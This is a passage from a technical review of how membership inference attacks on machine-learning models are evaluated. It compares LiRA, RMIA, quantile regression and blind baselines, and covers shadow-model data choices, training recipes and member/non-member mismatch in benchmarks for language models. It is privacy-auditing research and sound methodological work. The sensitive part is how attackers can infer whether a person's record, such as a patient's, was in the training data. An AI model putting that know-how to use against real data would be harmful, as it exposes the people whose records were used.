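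The uncorrected average AUC was too high in both cases, and the error grew as the training sets took up more of the pool. On the tissue images, either correction brought the estimate close to the reference. On the census records, the simple correction underestimated the AUC when the training share was large, and the decomposed correction generally stayed closer to the reference.

These experiments used small training sets and methods that probably involve little randomness of their own. Nobody has shown how large the bias is for a ResNet trained from scratch on 25,000 images, where the starting weights and the order of the examples may account for much more of the variation. If so, the bias would be smaller, and the simple correction would overshoot by more.

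Jälkö and colleagues recommend applying at least the simple correction in every evaluation with shadow models. For a privacy audit, it seems safer to report both the uncorrected and corrected results, because an estimate that is too low could give false reassurance. If the two-part formula holds, the variance with independent training sets lies between the observed variance and the simply corrected one, so the result for independent training sets should lie roughly between the two reported results. The decomposed correction narrows this range but requires many more models. Few models include a given record when the training share is small, and few exclude it when the share is large.

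### Which attacker the fixed pool represents

Whether the smaller variance is an error depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients with a certain disease and trains a model on the records of a random 1,000. An employee who has all 2,000 records and wants to know which ones the hospital used is in the position the experiment simulates. The employee can train shadow models on random halves of the same 2,000 records, and the small differences between those models are real, so the uncorrected result is right for this attacker.

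An outsider who holds one patient's record and some similar records from elsewhere faces more uncertainty, because the rest of the training set could be almost anything from the wider population. The outsider must therefore expect a wider range of outputs, both with and without the patient in the training set. The security game in the first section describes this outsider, because the challenger draws the training set from the population. An experiment with a fixed pool overstates the risk compared with that game.

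Differential privacy assumes an even better-informed attacker, who knows all the other records, so the only randomness left is in training. Anyone using membership inference as a rough check on worst-case leakage may therefore prefer the uncorrected figure, as long as they describe the attacker it assumes.

The effect is harder to defend when comparing results. Two evaluators could test the same training method with the same number of records and get different TPRs because one had a larger pool. The bias could also distort comparisons between training methods tested on the same split. Variance falls by nearly the full amount for a method with little randomness of its own but by much less for one that adds a lot of noise, so the first would look riskier than it should relative to the second.

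Carlini and colleagues tested whether overlap between the shadow models' data and the target's helps the attacker, and found no difference. That test is weak evidence about this bias, because they drew training sets of 50,000 from a collection of 270,000 images. The variance factor was about 0.8, which would raise the fraction in the AUC formula by only about 11%.

### The same split with better training

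The training recipe can matter much more than the split. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues kept the even split and the 256 shadow models of the original LiRA experiments and changed only how they trained the models. Their baseline copies the original recipe. The regularized version adds rotations, colour changes, CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another), dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) and a stronger penalty on large weights. The third version fine-tunes a network pre-trained on ImageNet for a few passes over the data, with similar regularization.

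| Dataset and training | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | LiRA TPR at 0.1% FPR | LiRA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, regularized | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 65.8% |
| CIFAR-10, regularized and pre-trained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100, regularized | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% | 75.3% |
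| CIFAR-100, regularized and pre-trained | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% | 67.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the TPR fell by a factor of nearly four with regularization, and by a factor of about 20 with both regularization and pre-training. The models also became more accurate. An evaluator who tests a poorly regularized model could therefore overstate the risk of a well-trained one many times over, however the data are split.

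The reductions are somewhat smaller when each model is attacked with the strongest version of LiRA. The figures above are for LiRA with a separate standard deviation for each record, which worked better on the baseline. On the other two CIFAR-10 models, LiRA with one shared standard deviation was stronger and found 3.5% and 0.8% of members. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues tested no attacks designed after LiRA. Their pre-trained model also has a different architecture from the others, so pre-training may not account for all of the last reduction.

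Most of the change doesn't show up in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy was 6.3 percentage points for the baseline and 4.7 for the regularized model, but the ratio of test loss to training loss fell from 71 to 1.9, because the baseline was far more confident about its training images than about others. Across 41 configurations, the rank correlation between this ratio and LiRA's TPR was 0.78. The ratio is a useful warning sign but doesn't replace running an attack. On CIFAR-100, for instance, the pre-trained model has a higher ratio than the regularized one but a lower TPR.

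Carlini and colleagues had already found that some CIFAR-10 models were 100 times more vulnerable than others with the same accuracy gap. They also found that more accurate models tended to be easier to attack, which seems to contradict the table. The results may differ because accuracy can improve for different reasons. In their tests, larger networks were more vulnerable and networks trained with stronger augmentation were less so.

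*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* reports an even larger effect for augmentation. With 30,000 training images and no augmentation, the target model had a test accuracy of 76.6%, and LiRA's TPR was 19.6% at an FPR of 0.1%. With all augmentation techniques combined, the accuracy rose to 89.2% and the TPR fell to 0.18%. Stopping training early also protected the model but reduced its accuracy. An early checkpoint with a TPR of 0.16% had a test accuracy of 68.3%, compared with 76.8% at the end of training.

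The 0.18% figure may understate the risk. When the target model was trained with all the techniques, an attacker whose shadow models used ordinary training did better than one who copied the full training recipe. An evaluator who tries only the matching recipe could therefore miss a stronger attack on a heavily augmented model.

### Repeating the split

Results from a single random split depend partly on chance, since the target model may happen to get more unusual images than average. Watson and colleagues repeated each experiment five times (three for ImageNet), each time drawing new public and private sets and new members and non-members. Their standard deviations therefore reflect variation from both the choice of data and the randomness of training.

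Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues used each shadow model as the target in turn, as did Bai and colleagues. This requires the evaluator to leave the current target out when estimating the IN and OUT distributions. Otherwise the target's output pulls the IN mean towards itself if the record is a member, or the OUT mean if it is not, and either shift makes the attack look better. The shift is small with 128 models in each group but can be serious with eight.

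Testing a single target model can mislead because the TPR varies across targets. For the CIFAR-10 baseline, the standard deviation of the TPR was 0.6 percentage points at an FPR of 0.1%. At 0.001%, the TPR was 4.0% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so one target could easily give 3% and another 5%. The relative spread is also larger for models that resist the attack better. At an FPR of 0.1%, the standard deviation was about 5% of the TPR for the baseline and about 25% for both the regularized and the pre-trained models. Showing that a well-trained model is safe therefore takes more targets than showing that an overfitted model leaks.

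Repeated splits of one pool don't show how much the result would change with a different pool. Each split reshuffles the same records, so if the pool contains many mislabeled or unusual images, every repetition includes them. The standard deviation across splits therefore probably understates uncertainty about the wider population, much as the variance across shadow models does. An evaluator with plenty of data can check this by repeating the whole experiment on two or three pools with no records in common.

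## How much data the attacker has relative to the target model

In the security game, the attacker can draw as many records from the population as they like, but an evaluator with a fixed data pool must decide how many records the attacker gets, whether the target model also trained on any of them, and how many shadow models the attacker may train. These decisions can change how strong an attack looks against the same target.

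Shokri and colleagues used shadow models, whose training sets the attacker knows, as stand-ins for the target. The attacker can apply what it learns from them to the target only if they behave like it, so the method assumes that their training sets are about the same size as the target's. Later evaluators have mostly kept that assumption, but a real attacker may not know how many records the owner used, or may not have that many.

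A model trained on more records usually does better on unseen ones. If the shadow training sets are larger than the target's training set, the OUT models are more confident on a record than the target would be without it, so members stand out less. If the shadow training sets are smaller, the OUT models are less confident, so ordinary non-members look like members.

The odd truck photograph from the LiRA example shows how sensitive the attack is to the size of the shadow sets. The photograph's scaled output has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2 in models not trained on it, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in models trained on it. Suppose these distributions describe the target correctly, but an offline attacker aiming for an FPR of 0.1% estimates the OUT mean one unit off because the shadow sets are the wrong size.

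| Shadow sets | Estimated OUT mean | Output needed to accuse | Actual FPR | Chance of catching a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | −4 | 2.18 | 0.48% | 79% |
| Same size | −3 | 3.18 | 0.10% | 43% |
| Too large | −2 | 4.18 | 0.02% | 12% |

If the evaluator sets the threshold by ranking the scores, shifting every OUT mean by the same number of standard deviations doesn't change the ROC curve. The curve gets worse when the shift is uneven, which is likely. Extra training data hardly changes the output on a typical photograph, since most models are already confident about it, but it can change the output on an odd one a great deal. Odd records are also the ones an attacker can most easily identify, so the uneven shift probably lowers the TPR mainly at low FPRs.

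### Experiments with larger and smaller shadow sets

*GLiRA* (Galichin, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test. They trained a target model on 50,000 images from CINIC-10 and gave an attacker running offline LiRA shadow sets of 25,000, 50,000 or 75,000 images that the target had not used. The attack improved as the shadow sets grew to 50,000 images, the size of the target's training set, but was notably worse at 75,000. They suggest that shadow models trained on more data generalize better and therefore imitate the target less well. They report the result only as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

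The limited pool may also have contributed. With the CIFAR-10 images removed, CINIC-10 has 210,000 images. Without the target's 50,000 images and the 50,000 test images, at most 110,000 remain for the shadow models. Two random sets of 75,000 from this pool share about 68% of their images, compared with 45% for two sets of 50,000. Shadow models trained on the larger sets are therefore more alike, so the attacker underestimates how much the output on a record varies. An experiment with a much larger pool would be needed to separate this effect from the better generalization.

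Galichin and colleagues' attack did not get worse at 75,000 images. It trains shadow models by distillation, so each one learns to reproduce the target model's outputs on the shadow images rather than only the correct labels. This keeps the shadow models close to the target, however much data they have. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) reports a similar result for an attacker who sees only the target's predicted labels and trains a shadow model on them. Against a target trained on 7,000 CIFAR-100 images, the attack improved as the shadow set grew from 5,000 to 42,000 images, because every extra image is also an extra query to the target. So a shadow set six times the size of the target's can help an attacker who copies the target, while one only 50% larger can hurt an attacker who trains shadow models independently.

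In *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2024) varied the amount of data used in an attack that needs less computation. The attacker trains one shadow model to imitate the target and one reference model to estimate how difficult each record is. A small classifier then combines the target's score on a record, its calibrated score and its label. With 25,000 CIFAR-10 images available to the attacker, they enlarged each model's training set in turn while keeping the other's at 5,000 images. The TPR at an FPR of 1% rose by similar amounts in both cases.

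They also did the reverse, changing the size of the target's training set while the attacker's sets stayed the same:

| Target's training images | Gap between training and test accuracy | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 37.9 points | 0.787 | 8.1% |
| 8,000 | 36.3 points | 0.783 | 7.6% |
| 9,500 | 34.1 points | 0.770 | 7.3% |
| 11,000 | 30.0 points | 0.761 | 6.1% |
| 12,500 | 26.9 points | 0.754 | 5.7% |

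Shi and colleagues attribute the trend to overfitting, which seems right. In their main experiments the shadow set had 7,500 images. If it was the same size here, and a size mismatch were the main influence, the attack should have been strongest against a target trained on about 7,500 images. Instead the TPR kept rising as the target's training set shrank to 6,500. Changing the size of that set to study the attacker's relative share of the data also changes how much the target overfits, so it is better to keep the target fixed and vary the shadow sets.

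Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, kept the target's training set fixed and varied the size of the attacker's shadow set. They were testing whether a phone can protect a model by running it in isolated hardware, where an attacker sees only its predicted labels and not its weights. Their attack assumes by default that the shadow set is as large as the target's training set. Because that may be unrealistic, they added runs with shadow sets a quarter and an eighth as large. The table gives the attacker's success rate, with averages over two architectures and three image datasets.

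| Attacker's view of the model | Equal size | One quarter | One eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, average of six tests | 81.1% | 79.7% | 76.1% |
| Labels only, average of six tests | 75.0% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| Weights, AlexNet on CIFAR-10 | 71.8% | 65.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels only, AlexNet on CIFAR-10 | 68.9% | 66.3% | 67.9% |
| Weights, AlexNet on CIFAR-100 | 84.0% | 83.9% | 76.9% |
| Labels only, AlexNet on CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

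Smaller shadow sets weakened the attacks on average, but not evenly. On CIFAR-100, the label-only attack on AlexNet fell to the level of guessing with a quarter-sized shadow set, while an attacker who saw the weights still succeeded 84% of the time with the same set. The model was evidently still leaking membership information that the label-only attack had not learned to detect. On CIFAR-10, with the shadow set at one eighth of its size, the attacker with access to the weights did worse than the one who saw only labels, probably because a classifier with many more inputs needs more training examples.

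The amount of data the attacker has also affects how effective the defence looks. Hiding the weights lowered the attacker's success rate by an average of 6.1 percentage points when the attacker had as much data as the target model, 11.7 when it had a quarter as much and 8.1 when it had an eighth. Abdollahi and colleagues' main figure of 8.3 points averages over all three sizes. These success rates cover all records, so they don't measure the effect at low FPRs.

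*Membership-Doctor* (2022) reports that attacks stayed effective when the shadow model's architecture, learning rate, batch size or number of training passes differed from the target's, and even when the attacker collected all the shadow images from the internet. These attacks train one classifier to recognize members in general. They probably tolerate a poor imitation of the target better than LiRA does, because they rely on a broad difference in confidence between members and non-members, while LiRA relies on estimates for individual records.

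### Overlap between the attacker's data and the target's

An attacker can have as many records as the target model's owner without having any of the same ones, so overlap and size are separate choices. Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of overlap on CINIC-10 in three set-ups, training the target and 128 OUT models on 50,000 images each. The attack was equally strong in the set-up where the shadow sets came from the whole collection, including images the target had trained on, and in the one where the attacker had only images the target had not used.

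In the remaining set-up, the target trained on CIFAR-10 and the attacker only on the images that CINIC-10 takes from ImageNet. This lowered the attack's TPR but raised its AUC considerably, and Carlini and colleagues did not explain why. Galichin and colleagues' attack also got weaker in a similar test. Using data from a different source therefore seems to affect the attack more than having no shared records.

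The result for overlap has a limit, however. With 50,000 images drawn from 270,000, a shadow model shares only about 19% of the target's training images on average, compared with 50% in the main CIFAR experiments, which use random halves of one pool. The table gives the overlap for several designs.

| Design | Share of the target's training set in a typical shadow set | IN models for the tested records |
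|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, random halves of one pool | 50% | Yes |
| Carlini and colleagues, CINIC-10, shared pool | 19% | No |
| Li and colleagues, separate pools plus tested records | 12.5% or less | Yes |
| Watson and colleagues, public and private data | 0% | No |
| Galichin and colleagues, separate pools | 0% | No |

The design in the third row comes from Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021), *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*. They randomly divide the data into an evaluation set of 5,000 records, a part for the target model and a part for the shadow models. The target trains on a random half of the evaluation set and takes the rest of its training records from its own part. Each shadow model trains on another random half of the evaluation set and takes the rest from the shadow models' part. With a training set of 10,000 records, 7,500 of the target's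 training records never appear in any shadow model's training set, yet each tested record has both IN and OUT models.

This is probably the best design for an attacker who knows which records to test but not what else the owner collected. Watson and colleagues instead give the attacker a public set and keep the target's data private. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, call this the usual division in work on shadow models. It suits offline attacks, which don't need IN models. Random halves of one pool suit the insider described in the previous section, who has the whole pool.

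Keeping the attacker's data separate from the target's leaves fewer records for training. Li and colleagues trained most of their targets on 10,000 records, partly because the shadow models needed records of their own. Their models averaged 78% accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 images and 37% on CIFAR-100, compared with about 92% and 60% for the models of Carlini and colleagues, who trained on 25,000. Separating the data makes the attacker more realistic but the target less so, and the extra overfitting could easily outweigh any advantage the attacker would gain from overlapping data. The evaluation set of 5,000 records also contains only 2,500 non-members, too few for a reliable TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

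An evaluator with enough data can avoid this trade-off. With small datasets, it seems better to use the shared pool and say so than to train an unrealistically weak target.

### Attacks that need few shadow models

An attacker with little computing power can't train 256 models, and newer attacks try to make up for that with other information. RMIA, the attack of Zarifzadeh and colleagues, compares the tested record with many other records from the population:

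1. Divide the probability that the target gives to the record's correct label by the average probability that the reference models give to it. The result indicates how much better the target does on this record than expected.
2. Do the same for each of a large number of population records.
3. The membership score is the share of population records whose ratio is lower. A stricter version requires the tested record's ratio to be higher by some factor γ.

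Suppose the target gives the odd truck photograph a probability of 88% and the reference models average 30%, a ratio of 2.9. If 97% of the population records have a lower ratio, the score is 0.97. If the reference models had more training data than the target and were 5% more confident on every record, all the ratios would fall by the same factor and the score would still be 0.97. This should make RMIA less sensitive to a uniform mismatch, but not to one that affects odd records more than typical ones.

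The offline version uses only OUT models and scales up their average to stand in for the missing IN models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared RMIA and LiRA on CIFAR-10, averaging over ten target models:

| Reference models | Attack | AUC | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LiRA, offline | 53.2% | 0.48% |
| 1 | RMIA, offline | 68.6% | 1.19% |
| 4 | LiRA, offline | 54.6% | 0.97% |
| 4 | LiRA, online | 67.0% | 1.38% |
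| 4 | RMIA, offline | 71.0% | 2.91% |
| 127 | LiRA, offline | 55.2% | 1.37% |
| 127 | RMIA, offline | 71.7% | 4.18% |
| 254 | LiRA, online | 72.0% | 3.39% |
| 254 | RMIA, online | 72.3% | 4.31% |

RMIA is much stronger than LiRA in offline attacks and when the attacker trains few reference models. Its advantage shrinks as the number of models grows, and the case for RMIA is weaker in online attacks with hundreds of models. With 254 models on CIFAR-100, LiRA had a slightly higher AUC (91.5% against 91.0%). RMIA had a higher TPR at an FPR of 0.01% (11.4% against 10.9%), but that difference is well within the variation between targets.

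RMIA also kept its advantage when the attacker's data came from a different source than the target's. With targets trained on CIFAR-10 and reference models on CINIC-10, all the attacks got worse, but with two reference models RMIA's AUC was up to 25% higher than LiRA's.

Bertran and colleagues' attack uses no shadow models. The attacker queries the target on records it was not trained on and notes its confidence on each. A separate model then learns, by quantile regression, to predict from the record alone a confidence level that the target would exceed on only a small share α of similar non-members. The attacker labels a record a member if the target's confidence on it is above the predicted level. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture, and Bertran and colleagues used the same pre-trained image network against all their targets.

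They trained each target model on half of a dataset and the attack model on the other half, so the attacker had as many records as the owner. They report precision, which converts to a TPR when there are equal numbers of members and non-members. The table shows precision at an FPR of 0.1%, with the implied TPR in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA, 2 shadow models | 83.2% (0.5%) | 98.7% (7.3%) | 56.0% (0.1%) |
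| LiRA, 8 shadow models | 93.7% (1.5%) | 99.0% (9.7%) | 98.7% (7.8%) |
| Quantile regression | 64.5% (0.2%) | 85.4% (0.6%) | 99.6% (28%) |

On ImageNet, quantile regression finds three to four times as many members, although the precisions of 98.7% and 99.6% look nearly the same. On the CIFAR datasets, it does far worse than even LiRA with two models. Bertran and colleagues think that 25,000 records were too few to train the attack model well. If so, quantile regression needs few models but a lot of data, and suits an attacker with many records and little computing power.

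Zarifzadeh and colleagues also tested quantile regression on ImageNet, where it identified only 0.06% of members at an FPR of 0.01%. That FPR is ten times lower than Bertran and colleagues', but this can hardly explain a TPR more than 400 times lower. Online LiRA with four models also did no better than guessing in Zarifzadeh and colleagues' test, while Bertran and colleagues' precision for LiRA with four models implies a TPR of about 2%. The two groups' target models probably leaked very different amounts, so it would be a mistake to compare one attack's result from one paper with another attack's result from the other.

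### Equal budgets when comparing attacks

A fair comparison gives each attack the same target models, data, number of shadow models and access to the target. Even then, the winner can depend on the budget. Shi and colleagues compared their attack with online LiRA on CIFAR-10 using the same number of auxiliary models for both:

| Auxiliary models | LiRA, TPR at 1% FPR | Shi and colleagues, TPR at 1% FPR | LiRA, AUC | Shi and colleagues, AUC |
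|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4% | 9.1% | 0.599 | 0.794 |
| 16 | 7.1% | 9.1% | 0.688 | 0.807 |
| 32 | 15.8% | 8.8% | 0.757 | 0.805 |
| 256 | 21.3% | 9.0% | 0.792 | 0.806 |

Bertran and colleagues describe the two attacks as similar in performance, with theirs needing far less computation. The AUCs are similar, but LiRA with 256 models finds more than twice as many members at an FPR of 1%. An evaluator who ran both attacks with two models, or both with 256, would have seen only part of this comparison. Bertran and colleagues ran LiRA with at most eight models on the image datasets because they lacked the computing power for more. They also plotted the published ImageNet curve for LiRA with 64 models, but that curve comes from a different target model.

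The number of shadow models can also be misleading, because an online attack with four models has only two IN and two OUT models per record. An attacker who knows all the records beforehand can use one shared set of models for LiRA, although Shi and colleagues say it needs a separate set for every record. Their own estimate of 4,867 minutes for 256 models and 25,000 records works out to 19 minutes per model, so it assumes one shared set. Reported computing time should include tuning, since one quantile regression attack on ImageNet took 16 GPU-hours, or 128 including the search for good settings.

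RMIA performs better when the attacker has more population data. With 254 reference models, its AUC was 58.7% when it compared each record with 25 population records, 68.3% with 2,500 and 69.2% with 25,000. Zarifzadeh and colleagues argue that every attack needs population data when shadow models are scarce; LiRA, for instance, then has to estimate one standard deviation from many records. RMIA's requirement is modest, since 2,500 records are a tenth of the target's training set, but an attacker with only a handful of similar records won't match the published results.

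Galichin and colleagues found a more extreme case in an earlier attack that distils the target and follows its loss during training. The original evaluation used very small targets and kept most of the data for the attacker. When Galichin and colleagues trained targets on 20,000 images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 didn't have enough images left for this attack, so they tested it only on CINIC-10, with 70,000 images for distillation. Against a ResNet-34, it identified 0.00% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 3.18% for offline LiRA. The attack's original success may have come partly from the large amount of data available to the attacker and the small, overfitted targets.

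Access to the target includes how many queries the attacker can make as well as what the target returns. On CIFAR-10, GLiRA identified 6.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, and offline LiRA identified 2.3% with the same 128 shadow models. But GLiRA also queries the target on the images in every shadow set, while LiRA needs only ten queries per tested record, so an owner who limits or monitors queries would hinder GLiRA much more. The comparison is fair for an auditor with unlimited access but probably not for an outsider who pays for each query.

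An attacker may also know the target model's architecture. When Galichin and colleagues replaced the ResNet-34 shadow models with VGG16, a different type of network, GLiRA's TPR on CIFAR-100 fell from 17.6% to 14.7% and LiRA's from 9.1% to 6.6%. Bertran and colleagues found that small differences in architecture hardly affect LiRA but large ones can weaken it considerably. Quantile regression avoids this problem, so a test in which the attacker knows the architecture gives LiRA an advantage it might not have in practice.

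Finally, each attack has to run at its best. Zarifzadeh and colleagues used the published code for offline LiRA and got much weaker results than Carlini and colleagues had reported. Two earlier papers had found the same, though one of them shares an author, Shokri, with the RMIA paper. In the RMIA paper's CIFAR-10 tests, offline LiRA had a lower AUC than the plain loss attack's 58.2%, even with 127 models. Part of RMIA's lead over offline LiRA may therefore reflect a problem with the baseline. The comparison with online LiRA is more convincing.

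### Language models

Matching the owner's data and training is hardest when the target is a large language model. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes retraining models under conditions close to the target's as the main obstacle to routine audits, even though RMIA needs fewer retrained models than LiRA.

Hayes and colleagues met that condition by training all the models themselves. A later version of their paper, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), describes models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on a public collection of web text. They used the Chinchilla scaling laws to set the amount of training text for each model size, so larger targets had larger training sets. At every size, each reference model was trained on a random half of the pool.

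The attacker's share of the data therefore stays the same at every model size, and the tests don't measure how well LiRA would work with reference sets a tenth the size of the target's training set. The finding that strong attacks can succeed against pre-trained language models applies to someone with about as much text as the developer and enough computing power to train many models of the same size. In practice, that is likely the developer, who can use the attack as an audit.

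## Members and non-members drawn from the same distribution

A fair test needs members and non-members that contain the same kinds of record, as well as equal numbers of each. Suppose the members are 1,000 Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and the non-members are 1,000 pages written in 2023 or later. Anyone can tell the groups apart by looking for dates, without querying the model. An attack that tells them apart may also be relying on dates, rather than on any sign that a page was in the training data.

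Choosing the members at random from the data pool avoids this problem, because members and non-members then differ only by chance in topic, length, date and any feature nobody thought to check. A rule that ignores the model flags both groups at the same rate, so its ROC curve is the diagonal. An attack whose curve reliably rises above the diagonal must therefore be using information from the model.

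van Dartel, Damie and Hahn (2025), in *Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in heterogeneous-data setups*, show how much the source of the non-members matters. They used records of about 900 heart patients from four hospitals. The target model trained on patients from one hospital, and the attacker had data from another. When the non-members came from the same hospital as the members, the attack did no better than guessing. They then replaced some or all of the non-members with patients from a third source.

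| Non-members from the third source | Attack accuracy | Accuracy if it rose in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 25% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| 50% | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| 75% | 70.2% | 80.4% |
| All | 91.2% | 91.2% |

A fixed attack's accuracy should change linearly with the mix. The measured values are up to 12 points off that line, so chance has a considerable effect, as expected with so few patients. The difference between the first and last rows is still far too large to be chance. Humphries and colleagues took their non-members from a third source, so this difference also explains why they had earlier reported accuracies of up to 90% on the same data.

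van Dartel and colleagues call the easier task "distribution membership" inference, because the attacker only has to recognize which hospital the training data came from. That may be worth knowing, but it isn't evidence about any individual patient. A mismatch between the attacker's data and the target's is a separate matter, and it usually makes an attack look weaker, not stronger.

### Non-members collected afterwards

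Outsiders who test a large language model usually can't split its training data at random, because the developer has already trained the model and often keeps the data secret. Instead, they guess that certain texts, such as old web pages that developers commonly use, are members, and they use texts published after the model's cutoff date as non-members.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reviewed this practice in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*. Two papers introduced it and reported AUCs of up to 0.8, and many of the ten or more new attacks proposed in 2024 relied on the same or similar datasets. Meeus and colleagues took six such datasets, used in more than ten papers, and trained a bag-of-words classifier on each. The classifier uses only which words a text contains, not their order, and never queries the language model. It often achieved a higher AUC than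 the published attacks.

Cleaning a random split can make its members and non-members differ. Web texts contain passages copied or quoted from one another, so a held-out text may share long passages with the training data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, point out that this overlap makes members and non-members harder to distinguish. They built their benchmark, MIMIR, from a random split of the Pile, a public collection of text, and removed duplicates. Meeus and colleagues warn that removing the duplicates may have made the two groups different.

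Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, tested six parts of MIMIR. Each has 1,000 members, but the number of non-members varies:

| Part of MIMIR | Non-members | Difference between members and non-members |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 268 | Large |
| PubMed Central | 491 | Large |
| arXiv | 500 | Large |
| Hacker News | 646 | Weaker |
| Wikipedia | 1,000 | Weaker |
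| Web pages | 1,000 | Weaker |

Members are easiest to tell apart from non-members in the three parts with the fewest non-members. This fits the explanation that removing duplicates discards ordinary non-members, such as code files with a common license text, and leaves the unusual ones.

Filtering is harmless if the evaluator applies the same rule to members and non-members and the rule depends only on the record itself, for instance on its length or language. A rule that compares records with the training set treats the two groups differently, because every member is in the training set by definition.

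### Blind baselines

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, developed a general check for this problem. They try to separate members from non-members without the model. If they succeed, the evaluation set is flawed. They used three methods:

- Date detection collects the dates mentioned in a text and calls it a member if all of them fall before some cutoff.
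- Bag-of-words classification trains on 80% of the members and non-members and is tested on the remaining 20%.
- Rare-phrase selection looks for words and short phrases that are much more common in members than in non-members, then calls any held-out text that contains one of them a member.

On eight published benchmarks, the best of these blind methods beat the best reported attack that had access to a model:

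| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv, all papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
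| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA consists of Wikipedia pages about events and uses the same two dates as the example at the start of this section. Date detection alone found 52.3% of the members at an FPR of 5%. In the benchmark that compares all older arXiv papers with those from a single month, Das and colleagues looked only at the years in each paper's citations and found that papers citing nothing from 2022 or later were always members.

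Members and non-members can differ even when evaluators try hard to match them. LAION-MI takes its non-members from a collection with foreign-language captions, translated into English, and keeps only a subset that a classifier had trouble distinguishing from members on average. But a few member captions contain stray Cyrillic letters or special spaces that the translation program hardly ever produces. These captions are too rare to affect the average much, but an attacker can use them to identify some members with confidence. For the Gutenberg books, the evaluators matched publication years, but the website had changed the format of its prefaces between the two collection dates, for instance by replacing links ending in ".htm" with ones ending in ".html".

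This problem is worse at low false-positive rates, where a few unusual records can produce most of the attack's confident membership predictions. An evaluator who checks only that the two groups look alike on average can therefore miss the differences that most affect the TPR at a low FPR.

Das and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about membership leakage from the existing evaluations. That seems right for WikiMIA, but the evidence is less clear elsewhere. Three of the blind method's leads are less than one percentage point. On BookMIA, the blind AUC fell to 80.3%, below the best attack's 88.0%, when no author appeared in both the classifier's training and test data. On the Gutenberg books, the blind TPR fell to 16.6%, slightly below the best attack's 18.8%, when Das and colleagues used only the text of the books. In these cases the published attacks may have picked up some real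 membership signal, but the members and non-members differ too much to tell how much.

A blind classifier is used to test the evaluation set. It isn't a realistic attacker, since it is trained on records whose membership is already known. A high score shows that members and non-members differ, but a score near chance doesn't rule out differences that this particular classifier failed to detect. A large language model captures far more about a text than word counts do, so its loss may still reflect differences in age or style that the blind classifier could not detect.

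### Newer benchmarks for text and images

Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, ran the same check on newer benchmarks, including ones for models that take both images and text. For images, they trained a small classifier on simple features such as texture patterns. The table gives AUCs, except for LAION-MI, where it gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Benchmark | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
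|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| WikiMIA-hard | 64.0% | 57.7% |
| VL-MIA-Text, 32 tokens | 96.2% | 84.9% |
| VL-MIA-Text, 64 tokens | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| VL-MIA-Flickr | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| VL-MIA-Flickr-2k | 74.0% | 98.6% |
| VL-MIA-DALL-E | 84.0% | 99.9% |
| LAION-MI, images | 2.4% | 1.1% |

Some newer datasets still have this flaw. The images in LAION-MI pass the test, with a TPR close to the 1% that guessing would give, but its captions failed the test of Das and colleagues, so evaluators need to check each type of data separately. On VL-MIA-Text, the published attacks beat the blind classifier, but the classifier's AUC of 84.9% without the model means that members and non-members are still very different. The attacks' 11-point advantage could come from detecting membership or from making better use of the same differences.

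A high AUC for a blind classifier makes the attack's own AUC hard to interpret, and subtracting one from the other is only a rough remedy. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a closer comparison, in which evaluators run the same procedure, with the same member and non-member labels, on a second "blind" model trained on entirely different data. They count only the accuracy above what they get on the blind model. The difference between the groups is the same in both tests, so this should remove most of the bias. The method requires a second model of similar quality that is known not to have trained on any of the records, which is hard to find for web text.

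Emelyanov and colleagues avoided the problem in their attack on fine-tuned models by training their detector on the same records scored by two models, one fine-tuned on those records and one not. Both classes therefore contained identical records.

### Models that come with a random split

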